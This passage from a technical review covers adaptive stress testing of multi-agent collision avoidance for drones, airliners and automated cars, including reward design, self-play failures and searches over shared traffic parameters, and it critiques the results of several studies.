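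In one example, called a "freeze", one drone receives "do not climb" and the other "do not descend". The instructions are compatible, but neither requires a drone to climb or descend, so both can obey by staying level at the same altitude. After 18 seconds the drones are 183 feet apart horizontally and only about 2 feet apart vertically. That is still outside the 50-foot limit, so the example shows a developing danger rather than a completed near-collision. The freeze resembles the failure of three ACAS X aircraft but requires only two drones.

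No AST study seems to have tested ACAS sXu with three or more drones. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023) applied AST to traffic with many aircraft in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, but they tested a learned policy. Yao and colleagues (2026) studied swarms of up to 15 drones, and Choi and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts among groups of three air taxis, but neither study tested ACAS sXu.

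AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect-and-avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) describes flight tests of ACAS Xu, the version for larger fixed-wing drones, which warned remote pilots of other traffic and advised them how to avoid it. The testers sent their results to the standards body RTCA. Such flights show whether the equipment works near real airports, but they don't measure how conflicts spread among many drones.

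Most validation still uses large sets of separate simulated encounters. Stroeve, a researcher at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, criticises these simulations for including too little variation in sensor errors and pilot behaviour. In dense traffic, a simulation that ends as soon as two aircraft have passed also misses any conflict the avoidance manoeuvre causes with a third.

### What the adversary should earn a reward for

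AST usually guides its search with the smallest distance between any two aircraft. For knock-on conflicts, this distance helps little until the search has almost succeeded. The table shows what happens in the three-drone example if the adversary can move C's line and neither A nor C reacts to the other.

| C's line, to the right of A's original line | Smallest distance between A and C | Smallest distance between any two drones | Knock-on conflicts |
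|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 240 m | 60 m | 0 |
| 200 m | 140 m | 60 m | 0 |
| 120 m | 60 m | 60 m | 0 |
| 80 m | 20 m | 20 m | 1 |

Reducing the distance between A and C from 300 to 120 metres brings the search much closer to a failure, but the usual miss distance stays at 60 metres because A and B always pass at that distance. Counting knock-on conflicts doesn't help either, since the count stays at zero until C is in the right place. Only the distance between A and C falls steadily as the search approaches a failure.

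Lipkis and Agogino's adversary gets feedback at every step because its reward includes the change in distance since the previous step. This works well with two drones. With three drones, A, B and C, the closest pair for the first 25 seconds is B and C, which fly in the same direction 113 metres apart. The distance between them doesn't change, so the adversary gets no useful feedback while A makes the sidestep that leads to the conflict.

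A tester could instead choose a pair before the search starts and reward the adversary for bringing those two together. Yao and colleagues similarly chose the attacked drone and its intended victim in advance. But with 30 drones, there are 435 pairs to try. The tester could also simulate each run a second time with avoidance off, and reward the smallest distance among pairs that had no conflict in that second run. This doubles the simulation time but covers all pairs in one search. Differential adaptive stress testing, the variant that compared ACAS X with TCAS, also runs two simulations side by side.

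The adversary's reward could increase with the number of knock-on conflicts or with the length of the chain, and these two rewards can rank scenes differently. Suppose A's sidestep causes four separate conflicts, which all four neighbours resolve easily. In another scene, A's sidestep makes C move, C's makes D move, and D then passes dangerously close to E, at 12 metres. The first scene scores higher if the reward counts conflicts, with four against three, but the second scores higher if it measures chain length, with three links against one.

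Chain length is harder to compute because it requires identifying which manoeuvre caused which conflict. A simple rule could link two conflicts if an aircraft was still avoiding the first when the second appeared, but in dense traffic this would also link conflicts that happened to coincide. A better check is to rerun the simulation without the first manoeuvre. If the second conflict disappears, the manoeuvre was necessary for it.

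Either reward can also distort the search for the most probable failure. With a bonus of 10 points per knock-on conflict, a near-collision after three of them gets 30 extra points, so it would outrank a near-collision without any even if its disturbances were 10^13 times less probable. The tester can avoid this by giving the bonus during the run, so that the adversary learns which steps help, and deducting the same total at the end. Failures then stay ranked by probability. The distance term of Lipkis and Agogino largely preserves this ranking too, because its changes add up to the difference between the starting and final distances, which hardly varies among failures from the same start.

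### When pairwise tests are enough

Defenders of pairwise tests can argue that long chains hardly ever happen in thin traffic, and the safety record of airliners gives this some support. According to Katz and colleagues, jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025 while the rate of mid-air collisions fell by a factor of nearly one hundred, to about one in 650 million flight hours. But controllers and flight planning keep most airliners well apart before collision avoidance has to act, so the record doesn't show that pairwise tests would be enough for drones without those protections.

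The 2017 formula gives a rough idea of what counts as thin traffic. For a long count of conflicts, ρ_max is 1 divided by the product of the required separation and the extra distance that the software checks after each conflict. If the drones in the example check 30 seconds ahead, that distance is about 300 metres and ρ_max is 1/(50 m × 300 m), or about 67 drones per square kilometre at one altitude. Dividing the density by ρ_max gives E, the number of new conflicts per avoidance manoeuvre. The last column assumes that each conflict in a chain is equally likely to cause another.

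| Drones per square kilometre | New conflicts per manoeuvre | Original conflicts for each conflict three links down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | about 300,000 |
| 7 | 0.1 | about 860 |
| 33 | 0.5 | about 8 |

Long chains of knock-on conflicts are part of ordinary traffic at 33 drones per square kilometre, but a tester loses little by ignoring them at one drone per square kilometre. Even at the lowest density, about one manoeuvre in 67 leads directly to a new conflict, so scenes with three drones may still be worth testing if the consequences are serious.

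Simulations can show more directly where predictions from pairs begin to fail. In a 2018 study, Sunil and colleagues predicted the number of conflicts from the number of pairs and the chance that any two aircraft would meet. With avoidance off, this was about 90% accurate at all densities from 8 to 80 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. They also assumed that an aircraft has as many conflicts per mile with avoidance on as with it off. In their standard set-up, this assumption held up to a density of about 40, somewhat above the 2017 peak of 32 in Dutch upper airspace. At higher densities, aircraft had more conflicts per mile with avoidance on than with it off, probably because chains concentrated conflicts in parts of the airspace. The difference was small, since even at a density of 80 an aircraft would have to fly more than 1,000 extra miles to meet one conflict more than the model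 predicted.

A threshold of 40 applies only to that separation software and those routes. It also concerns predicted conflicts, most of which never become dangerous. For ACAS sXu, a tester would need to simulate whole streams of drones at increasing densities and count the near-collisions. If pair tests give one near-collision in 10,000 encounters, a simulation with a million similar pair encounters should produce about 100. A count close to 100 would support the pair test results at that density. If the count were 400, about 300 near-collisions would have come from something the pair tests leave out. Rerunning those cases without the earlier avoidance manoeuvres would show how many were knock-on conflicts.

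## Thirty aircraft, most flying the same learned policy

A search for failures in a stream of air traffic can use several adversaries at once. Guo and colleagues make one, two or five of 30 airliners adversaries and have copies of one learned policy fly the rest. They count a conflict when two aircraft are less than 3 nautical miles apart, not when software predicts they will be.

*Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (Brittain and Wei, 2019) introduced the tested policy, a neural network that keeps aircraft apart by changing their speeds. Every aircraft uses a copy of the same network, but each copy receives information about its own aircraft's surroundings, so the copies can act differently. In the original test, 30 aircraft using the policy flew through a sector with three routes and two crossings, and an average of 29.99 per run got through without a conflict. The mean and standard deviation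 are consistent with a single conflict between two aircraft across all 200 runs.

### The sector and the adversaries

The sector in the stress test has two routes that cross once. All the aircraft are Airbus A320s. They enter four to six minutes apart and cannot leave their routes. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft slows down, holds its speed or speeds up, staying between 156 and 346 knots. An adversary receives the speed, acceleration, route and position of its own aircraft and of the five nearest ones.

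A single neural network gives the probabilities of the three actions for one adversary at a time, so the search never compares the 3^5 = 243 joint choices that five adversaries have at each step. During training, the network learns from the experience of all adversaries, and each adversary receives a copy of the updated network. During a test, each copy acts only on what its own aircraft observes. Five adversaries therefore provide five times as much experience per run as one, and a tester can add more adversaries without changing the network.

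In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) explain why aircraft that learn separately often fail to learn well. Each one treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too. Sharing a network reduces this problem, but the adversaries' behaviour still changes throughout training.

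Guo and colleagues also assign the roles at random in every training run. If the tested aircraft were always in the lead, an adversary could learn a fixed routine for catching up with it. Five adversaries can be chosen from 30 aircraft in 142,506 ways, so the network has to learn to respond to the situation.

### A reward without probabilities

At each step, an adversary whose nearest neighbour is d nautical miles away receives

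- 1 if d is less than 3;
- α + δd if d is between 3 and 10;
- 0 otherwise.

The constant δ must be negative for the reward to rise as the aircraft get closer. The reward is roughly the tested policy's reward with the sign reversed. With the same constants, an adversary 4 miles from another aircraft would receive 0.08 per step. It would earn more from 13 such steps, or about two and a half minutes, than from a conflict, so it might gain by trailing an aircraft before closing in.

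The study has no disturbance model and its reward contains no log-probability, so an adversary can change speed every 12 seconds without penalty. Suppose real crews hold their speed in 98% of steps, speed up in 1% and slow down in 1%. A run with ten speed changes is then about 10^16 times less probable than an equally long run with two. The search ignores this difference because it maximizes the number of conflicts rather than looking for the most probable one.

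The reward also doesn't depend on whether the nearest neighbour is an adversary or a tested aircraft. A conflict between two adversaries adds 2 points, one for each adversary, although it involves no tested aircraft. A conflict between an adversary and a tested aircraft adds 1 point. A conflict between two tested aircraft adds none, although it may reveal the most about the policy, because the policy controls both aircraft.

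### Trained against random adversaries

Guo and colleagues compare the trained adversaries with ones that choose actions at random. The table gives the number of aircraft that had a conflict per run, averaged over 200 runs.

| Adversaries | Between adversaries | Adversary and tested aircraft | Between tested aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trained | 0 | 1.84 | 0.18 | 2.02 |
| 1, random | 0 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
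| 2, trained | 0.03 | 3.52 | 0.34 | 3.89 |
| 2, random | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.21 | 2.12 |
| 5, trained | 0.16 | 4.97 | 0.17 | 5.30 |
| 5, random | 0.40 | 4.53 | 0.27 | 5.20 |

Training raises the total by 68% with one adversary and 83% with two, but by only 2% with five. Excluding conflicts between adversaries, the increase with five is still only 7%.

Five random adversaries seem to have left plenty of room for training to cause more conflicts. An adversary's run ends at its first conflict, so if each conflict involves two aircraft, five adversaries could account for up to ten failed aircraft. On that assumption, 53% of adversaries in the five-adversary runs ended in a conflict, whether trained or random. With a single adversary, the share was 92% for trained adversaries and 52% for random ones.

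A second set of tests makes crowding an even less likely explanation. In these tests, one, two, five or ten of the 30 aircraft receive no information about the others and therefore hold their speed. For the tests with five adversaries, the table gives the share of them that ended in a conflict, calculated in the same way.

| Aircraft without communication | Trained adversaries | Random adversaries |
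|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 85% | 51% |
| 2 | 86% | 50% |
| 5 | 72% | 52% |
| 10 | 87% | 48% |

A single aircraft that holds its speed can hardly explain a rise from 53% to 85%, especially since the random adversaries did no better with it present. If each setting had its own training run, the run with five adversaries and full communication probably went badly. Training also seems to have gone badly with two adversaries and one aircraft without communication, where 50% of the trained adversaries and 53% of the random ones ended in a conflict. In the other settings with two adversaries and at most two aircraft without communication, about 90% of the trained adversaries did. Guo and colleagues give one figure per setting, so the spread between training runs is unknown. Repeating the training several times would show whether five adversaries are harder to train or this run was unlucky.

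### Do adversaries push tested aircraft into each other?

Guo and colleagues conclude that adversaries can force tested aircraft into conflicts with one another. They cite the tests with communication loss, where such conflicts were more common with trained adversaries than with random ones in 9 of the 12 settings.

Many of the individual differences are small. Across the 12 settings, tested aircraft had about 296 conflicts with each other in 2,400 runs with trained adversaries, and 193 in 2,400 runs with random ones. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but it amounts to only one extra conflict in about 23 runs, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the three settings where exactly two aircraft lack communication.

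The tests with full communication do not show the effect. One trained adversary led to about 18 such conflicts, compared with about 17 for one random adversary. The counts were about 34 and 21 with two adversaries, and about 17 and 27 with five. Chance could explain any of these differences, including the fall with five adversaries.

The adversaries get no reward for conflicts between tested aircraft, so any pushing is a side effect of their attempts to get close to other aircraft. Adding a reward for these conflicts would direct the search toward them. A tester could also rerun each conflict with the adversaries holding their speed, to see whether it still happens.

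The tests with communication loss also reveal a weakness that does not depend on an adversary. In runs with one trained adversary and one aircraft without communication, conflicts between the aircraft without communication and tested aircraft involved 0.97 aircraft per run. This means a conflict in about half of all runs, roughly as many as a randomly acting adversary causes. Some of these conflicts may have been unavoidable, but the aircraft without communication was only holding its speed. Under the probabilities assumed above, holding speed is by far the most probable behaviour, so a search with a disturbance model might well return such a conflict as the most probable failure.

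During the policy's original training, every other aircraft used the same network, so the policy had presumably learned to act as if other aircraft would adjust their speed too.

### Copies in training and strangers in traffic

Research on driving has measured this effect more directly. In self-play, one policy controls all vehicles in the simulation and learns from encounters with copies of itself. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested such policies among copies of themselves and among vehicles that replay recorded human driving. Some policies also learned to stay close to a model of human driving built from a small amount of recorded data.

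| Human data used in training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed humans | Of these, the policy's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The replayed vehicles cannot react and sometimes drive into the tested car from behind, so the last column is the fairest comparison with the tests among copies. The policy trained without human data caused collisions among humans about twice as often as it had collisions among copies. The policy trained with 30 hours of human data had almost no collisions among copies but caused collisions in 0.8% of the human scenes. A stress test in which every car runs the same policy could miss these failures.

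Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show how testing a policy against copies of itself can hide a fault. In 63 scenes, two copies approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other from a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed, but they never did. In 59% of the scenes, however, the car on the main road gave way to the one from the side road. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scene. The copies avoid each other without following the priority rule, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

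Policies trained through self-play can work with agents other than their copies. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the improvements from its training method persisted among replayed human drivers and in "cross-play", where policies from separate training runs meet. Training with copies also isn't clearly better than training without them. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained with up to ten copies of itself performed about as well as one trained as the only learning vehicle in traffic.

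Results for drone traffic are similarly mixed. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated two delivery companies flying drones over a suburb of Dallas. Each company had ten drones that shared one policy, and the two policies were trained separately but in the same airspace. When the drones were equally capable, each run averaged 0.26 near-collisions between the companies, compared with 0.02 within each company.

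The layout of the routes explains this more simply than the idea that copies cooperate best with each other. All these near-collisions happened at two merging points, where a route used by one company always joins a route used by the other. None happened at the crossing, where drones of the same company also meet. When the second company used a fixed set of rules instead of a learned policy, the total fell from 0.30 to 0.14. A learned policy can therefore deal safely with a very different partner if it has trained with that partner.

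### When every copy waits

Copies that are too cautious can block each other. Sisask and colleagues also tested their policy among the standard vehicles of a driving simulator, and it got stuck in 17% of the scenarios. In one typical case, the car pulled out to pass another vehicle while a third came towards it. The car and the oncoming vehicle braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way.

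Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that in most of the remaining failures of a well-trained self-play policy, the car keeps giving way or stays stuck until its time runs out. A failure search that counts only collisions would classify these runs as safe.

To correct these failures, Wei and colleagues return to an earlier moment in the failed run and try again with the stuck car driving in each of five styles, from cautious to aggressive. They give every vehicle the same random numbers in each attempt, so differences between attempts come from the change of style and its consequences. An attempt succeeds only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road, unless it did so at the same time or earlier in the failed run. The attempt must then succeed again with new random numbers. The policy learns from the attempts that pass both tests.

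After finding a failure, a stress tester could use the same procedure to see which agent's behaviour mattered and when it began to matter. The procedure requires separate random numbers for each agent.

Aircraft cannot stop and wait, so the same kind of deadlock can end in a collision. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, compares such situations to two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side and blocking each other.

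### Two copies head-on

Suppose two identical drones with the same policy fly straight towards each other at the same altitude and speed. With perfect sensors, they receive the same inputs. If the policy always gives the same output for the same input, both drones make the same move.

This is harmless if the move is a right turn, because each drone turns to its own right and they pass each other. But if they can only climb or descend, both climb and remain on a collision course. They need to make different moves, but nothing in their inputs determines which drone should make which move. Two aircraft that approach a crossing at the same speed and distance, and can only change speed, have the same problem. If both slow down equally, they still arrive together.

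Two drones flying the same policy can still choose opposite directions if the policy chooses at random. If each drone climbs or descends with probability 1/2, they choose opposite directions half the time. The chance that they fail to do so in three independent attempts is 1/8. Brittain and colleagues cite uncertainty about other aircraft's actions as a reason to use policies with some randomness.

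The drones will rarely be at exactly the same altitude. Suppose that under the policy, a drone climbs if it appears to be the higher of the two and descends otherwise. Each drone measures the difference in altitude with its own error, which has a standard deviation of 10 feet.

| True difference in altitude | Chance that both move the same way |
|---|---|
| 0 feet | 50% |
| 10 feet | 27% |
| 20 feet | 4.4% |
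| 30 feet | 0.3% |

The danger is confined to a narrow range of starting positions, which a test with random starts may seldom reach. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) uses random starting positions in one experiment to avoid the deadlocks that symmetry promotes. A tester looking for failures should deliberately include symmetric starts.

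A measure of symmetry could also guide the search. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) predicts a deadlock when the angle between two robots' relative position and relative velocity is close to zero, and then slightly changes a robot's speed. The search could reward an adversary for making this angle smaller.

*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) lists other ways to break the tie, including random movements, priority for whoever arrives first, and auctions for the right to go. ACAS X uses the aircraft's identification numbers. This breaks the tie for every pair, but the three-aircraft tests showed that the agreements between pairs can still form a circle.

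### Errors that all copies share

The second aircraft in an encounter is often a backup, because it can still move away if the first one fails to react. This backup is less reliable if both aircraft fly the same policy. Suppose two systems each fail to react in 1% of encounters. If the systems are different and their failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in 10,000. If they are copies and the same feature of the encounter makes both fail, both can fail in up to one encounter in 100.

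A false message can affect many copies of a policy in the same way. Small drones typically broadcast the position they get from GPS. If one drone broadcasts a position too far to the left, all its neighbours receive the same false position, and those flying the same policy may all move right, towards any obstacle there. A disturbance model that gives each neighbour an independent error in that drone's position would greatly underestimate the probability of this shared mistake.

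In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for a fleet of drones to withstand such errors. With a set probability, an adversary changes everything a drone observes at a given moment, including its own position and its neighbours'. Each value can change only within a fixed limit. For positions, that limit reflects the size of GPS errors measured in cities.

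If a drone observes six numbers for itself and six for each of five neighbours, and the adversary moves each to its upper or lower limit, there are 2^36, or about 69 billion, combinations. Zongo and colleagues avoid searching through them by using the policy's network, which also estimates future reward. The gradient of that estimate shows how it changes with each observed number, and the adversary moves every number to its limit in the direction that lowers the estimate. For small errors, this is close to the worst combination, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of observed values.

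The trained policy kept collisions near zero even when the adversary corrupted 35% of observations, and did better than a policy trained without an adversary. The same calculation could help a stress tester find harmful sensor errors quickly, but it requires access to the network, which a black-box test lacks. It also treats all errors within the limits as equally acceptable, so a search for the most probable failure would still need a model of how often each error occurs and how often several drones share it.

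## Crowds and traffic streams: disturbing shared parameters

The search can disturb a whole crowd by setting a few population-level parameters, such as crowd density, mean walking speed, reaction time or the share of people who ignore traffic lights. It does not steer individuals; the simulator draws each person's movements at random from the distribution these parameters define.

The size of the search space no longer depends on the number of agents. In the crosswalk tests, the adversary set six numbers per pedestrian at every step, which would come to 300,000 numbers for 500 pedestrians over 100 steps. A crowd of any size needs only the four parameters above, although each run still takes longer with more people.

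### Searching over the speed limits of an air sector

Bayesian optimisation is a common way to search over a few numbers when each test is slow. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untested setting x, the model gives a predicted number of failures μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is larger far from the settings already tested. The next test uses the setting with the highest value of μ(x) + kσ(x), where a larger k favours unexplored settings. If k is 2, a setting close to earlier tests, with a prediction of 1.2 failures and a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 1.4. A setting in an unexplored region, with a prediction of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, scores 1.8, so the search tests that one, refits the model and chooses again. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*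 (2025) applies the method first to three numbers that describe a driving scene and then to six, including wind gust strength and road friction.

Guo and colleagues used it on their sector with 30 airliners. In the first test they varied the minimum speed that all aircraft must keep, and in the second they varied the minimum and maximum together. Every aircraft followed the learned policy in both tests, so there were no adversaries. In a third test, the search chose the minimum speed and the number of adversaries before each run, and a neural network steered the adversaries during the run. The table gives the number of aircraft per run that had a conflict, at the worst setting each search found.

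| What the search sets | Range | Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | 156–280 knots | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed | 156–280 and 300–346 knots | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed and adversaries | 156–280 knots; 1, 2 or 5 adversaries | 7.00 | 4.80 |

Changing the two speed limits caused about as many conflicts as five trained adversaries had caused at the ordinary limits (5.30), probably because the policy can keep aircraft apart only by changing their speeds. With the ordinary range of 156 to 346 knots, one aircraft can gain three nautical miles on another in about a minute. With a range of 280 to 300 knots, this takes nine minutes. Some of these conflicts may therefore have been unavoidable for any policy that controls only speed.

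The comparison with random search is less certain than it looks in the table. All six figures are multiples of 0.2, so Guo and colleagues probably ran each setting only five or ten times. With ten runs, 1.60 and 1.00 correspond to eight and five conflicts between pairs of aircraft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between 5.40 and 2.60, or 27 and 13 conflicts, is harder to attribute to chance. Because the worst setting is chosen as the highest of many noisy averages, its average also tends to be too high, so a tester should rerun that setting with new random numbers.

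In the third test, the random search also moved the adversaries at random. The difference between 7.00 and 4.80 therefore reflects both a better choice of settings and better-trained adversaries. Guo and colleagues note that the Bayesian search got stuck several times at settings that were only locally the worst.

Guo and colleagues built on *Stress Testing of UAS Traffic Management Decision Making Systems* (2020), in which Yang, Egorov and colleagues tested software that manages drone traffic. According to Guo and colleagues, the earlier team used optimisation to find the environment settings that led to the most failures, then revised those settings to make the system safer. This method could not find failures that also require dangerous manoeuvres, so Guo and colleagues added the adversaries.

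### Density and the share of drones that cooperate

Some parameters affect the outcome so predictably that searching for the worst setting is pointless. In *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, Evans, Egorov and colleagues (2023) simulated drones that reserve blocks of airspace before take-off. A scheduling service delays each departure until the drone's blocks no longer overlap with any other drone's. The researchers varied the traffic from 100 to 600 flights per hour and changed the share of participating flights in steps of 25 percentage points.

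When all drones took part, the service prevented about 99% of collisions at every traffic density. When only 75% took part, this benefit shrank by 25% for evenly spread flights and by 41% for a realistic mix of flights over Denver. Roughly 26% and 42% of the original collisions therefore remained, compared with about 1% with full participation.

The service protects a pair of drones only if both have reserved their airspace. When 75% of drones do so, it protects 0.75² = 56% of pairs, so the benefit should shrink by 44%, which is close to the Denver result. It is unclear why the benefit shrank by only 25% for the evenly spread flights.

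More traffic and less cooperation always led to more collisions in these simulations. A search free to choose any value would therefore choose 600 flights per hour and no cooperation, a result an engineer could have predicted without the search. Finding the smallest departure from ordinary conditions that causes failures is more useful, but it requires a measure of how plausible each setting is.

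Crowds of pedestrians show a similar trend. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a simulated robot that crosses an area among pedestrians who don't avoid it. With the best control method tested, the robot succeeded in about 95% of 100 scenarios with five pedestrians, 92% with ten and 82% with fifteen. If each pedestrian were an independent danger, the result for five would imply success rates of about 90% with ten and 86% with fifteen, so these rates alone don't show that pedestrians are more dangerous in combination. But in some of the failures, several pedestrians together blocked every escape route, although the robot could have avoided any one of them alone.

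### How plausible is a shared shift?

AST measures plausibility by the log-probability of the disturbances. Suppose the speeds in a crowd come from a shifted distribution q instead of the ordinary distribution p. For one person with speed x, the log-likelihood ratio is log(p(x)/q(x)). Averaged over draws from q, this ratio equals −KL(q‖p), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much q differs from p. If the N people in the crowd are independent, their logs add up, so

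expected log-likelihood ratio = −N × KL(q‖p).

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, whose means differ by δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2. In this case, the average log-probability in the AST reward also falls by exactly Nδ²/2. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations lowers it by 0.02 points per person.

| People | Cost of the shift | Distance of the crowd's average from normal |
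|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 standard errors |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1.1 standard errors |
| 500 | 10 | 4.5 standard errors |
| 5,000 | 100 | 14 standard errors |

If people walk at 1.40 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 m/s, the shift lowers the average to 1.36 m/s, a change hardly anyone would notice. But under the independent model, a crowd of 500 would be this slow by chance only about once in 250,000 times. If the model also drew a new speed for everyone at each of 100 steps, the penalty would rise from 10 points to 1,000.

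The model goes wrong because it treats a slow crowd as 500 separate coincidences. In reality, rain may slow everyone down at once. A better model first draws the shared condition θ, such as rain or an alarm, and then each person's behaviour given that condition. The score of a run becomes

log p(θ) + Σ log p(x_i | θ),

where the sum covers all people. The first term is the prior for the shared condition, and the search pays it only once. The table applies this to two invented causes and a crowd of 500.

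| Cause | Probability | Shift in speed | Cost if people are independent | Cost with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 in 10 | 0.2 standard deviations slower | 10 | 2.3 |
| Alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 2 standard deviations faster | 1,000 | 9.2 |

For 500 people, rain is more than 2,000 times as likely as coincidence to be the reason for the slow speeds. With fewer than about 115 people, coincidence is more likely, because it adds 0.02 per person to the negative log-likelihood, while rain adds a fixed 2.3 (115 × 0.02). The choice of prior therefore matters most in large crowds, where searching over shared parameters is most attractive.

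A shared shift needs a cause that affects everyone, and the prior should reflect how often that cause occurs. If every shift is equally probable, the search will choose the largest one. *MengeROS* (2018), a crowd simulator for testing robots, gives the example of a shopping mall whose crowd varies with the time of day, the day of the week and special events. A tester could measure speeds and densities under each condition and count how often it occurs.

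For road traffic, *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) adjusts the number of vehicles entering a simulation until average speed and density match those on real roads. Repeating this with data from many days would show how much the fitted values vary, and that variation could serve as the prior. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian optimisation to estimate the probability of failure, which requires the search to account for how often each setting occurs.

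### One driving style for five cars

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) searched over a driving style that several cars share, with a prior learned from data. Five cars surround the tested car on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The same neural network drives all five, and the search changes 404 of its weights, along with the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds. The number of weights would be the same with 50 cars, although each extra car would add four starting values.

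O'Kelly and colleagues obtained the prior by training several networks to imitate recorded highway traffic and fitting a normal distribution to the networks' weights. They then used the cross-entropy method to shift this distribution towards dangerous runs. The search could move the mean of each weight by at most 0.01, which kept the driving reasonably humanlike.

The shifted distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary traffic. The other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it started 20% faster. Risky lane changes and hard braking became more common.

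The search saved computation for a car steered by camera images but not for one that used laser measurements. For the laser car, the search took 500,000 simulations, and its 100,000 final runs then estimated the probability of the rarest events about as precisely as 200,000 ordinary runs, so simulating ordinary traffic would have taken fewer simulations overall. For the camera car, the search took only 20,000 simulations, and its 50,000 final runs were as precise as roughly 200,000 to 300,000 ordinary ones.

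The learned prior may understate shared shifts because it measures how much networks differ when they imitate the same traffic data. Those differences mostly reflect uncertainty about how the recorded drivers behave, and behavior may change much more between a dry afternoon and a foggy morning. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) instead models the surrounding drivers as only partly rational, which makes it easier to interpret what the search has changed. The paper reports a 33% speed-up over the cross-entropy method.

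### Failures that turn on one person's act

Disturbing shared parameters is a poor way to find a failure that depends on what one person does. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if that person's acceleration is at least four standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 32,000 draws. An adversary that steers this pedestrian can cause the collision directly, for a penalty of about 8 points. Shifting the whole crowd by one standard deviation makes that acceleration about 43 times as frequent, but still only once in 740 draws. It also makes 499 people who have nothing to do with the collision behave unusually.

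Such a failure may not even affect the search. If a setting causes a collision in one run out of 1,000, ten runs will produce no collisions 99% of the time. Nothing then directs the optimiser to explore that setting further. Using the average miss distance instead of the number of collisions helps if near misses become closer as the danger grows, but not if the failure depends on one sudden movement.

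*Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures of this kind in software that manages drone traffic. At each step, a neural network picks one drone and one fault to inject, such as a degraded network connection. With N drones and m kinds of fault, it has N × m choices, so the number of choices grows in proportion to the number of drones. In tests covering 700 hours of simulation, the method found failures eight times as efficiently as expert-guided testing. Unlike a search over traffic density, it can target one drone at a critical moment.

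The two kinds of search also give an engineer different information. A dangerous setting shows the conditions under which the system becomes unreliable, and the engineer might respond by limiting traffic or speed. To find out what to repair in the software, the engineer still has to look at individual runs from that setting.

### Searching on two levels

A two-level search combines both approaches. An outer search chooses the shared parameters before the run, and an inner search steers a few agents during it. Guo and colleagues' third test uses Bayesian optimisation for the outer search and reinforcement learning for the inner one, but neither search includes a probability term.

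Adding such terms would let the search trade unusual conditions against unusual acts. Suppose a pedestrian has to make a movement four standard deviations from the mean to cause a collision on a dry day, but only three on a wet day because the car needs longer to stop. The dry collision has a penalty of 4²/2 = 8 points. The wet one has a penalty of 3²/2 = 4.5 points for the movement and 2.3 for the rain, or 6.8 in total. The wet collision is therefore more than three times as probable, though neither the rain nor the smaller movement would cause a collision alone.

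The drawback is that this requires many simulations. If the outer search tries 50 settings and the inner search needs 1,000 runs for each, the test takes 50,000 runs. Training a single adversary for all settings, with the setting as an input, can reduce this number. Koren and Kochenderfer did something similar when they trained one network for a range of starting conditions at a crosswalk.

A poorly trained adversary can also make a setting look fairly safe when it isn't, so the outer search looks elsewhere. Guo and colleagues' five adversaries may have been poorly trained. Repeating the inner search for a few of the apparently safe settings would reveal some of these errors, but would require still more runs.

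The inner level can choose goals for the road users instead of controlling every movement. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (2025), Bayesian optimisation chooses where the other road users are heading, and a learned traffic simulator generates their movements. The search found a variety of dangerous encounters within 75 runs. The simulator keeps the movements close to those it has learned, so the search cannot simply make someone swerve into the tested car. However, each road user needs a goal, so the number of parameters again grows with the number of road users, unless whole groups share a destination, such as the exit of a stadium after a match.

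## Whether adversaries acting together produce realistic failures

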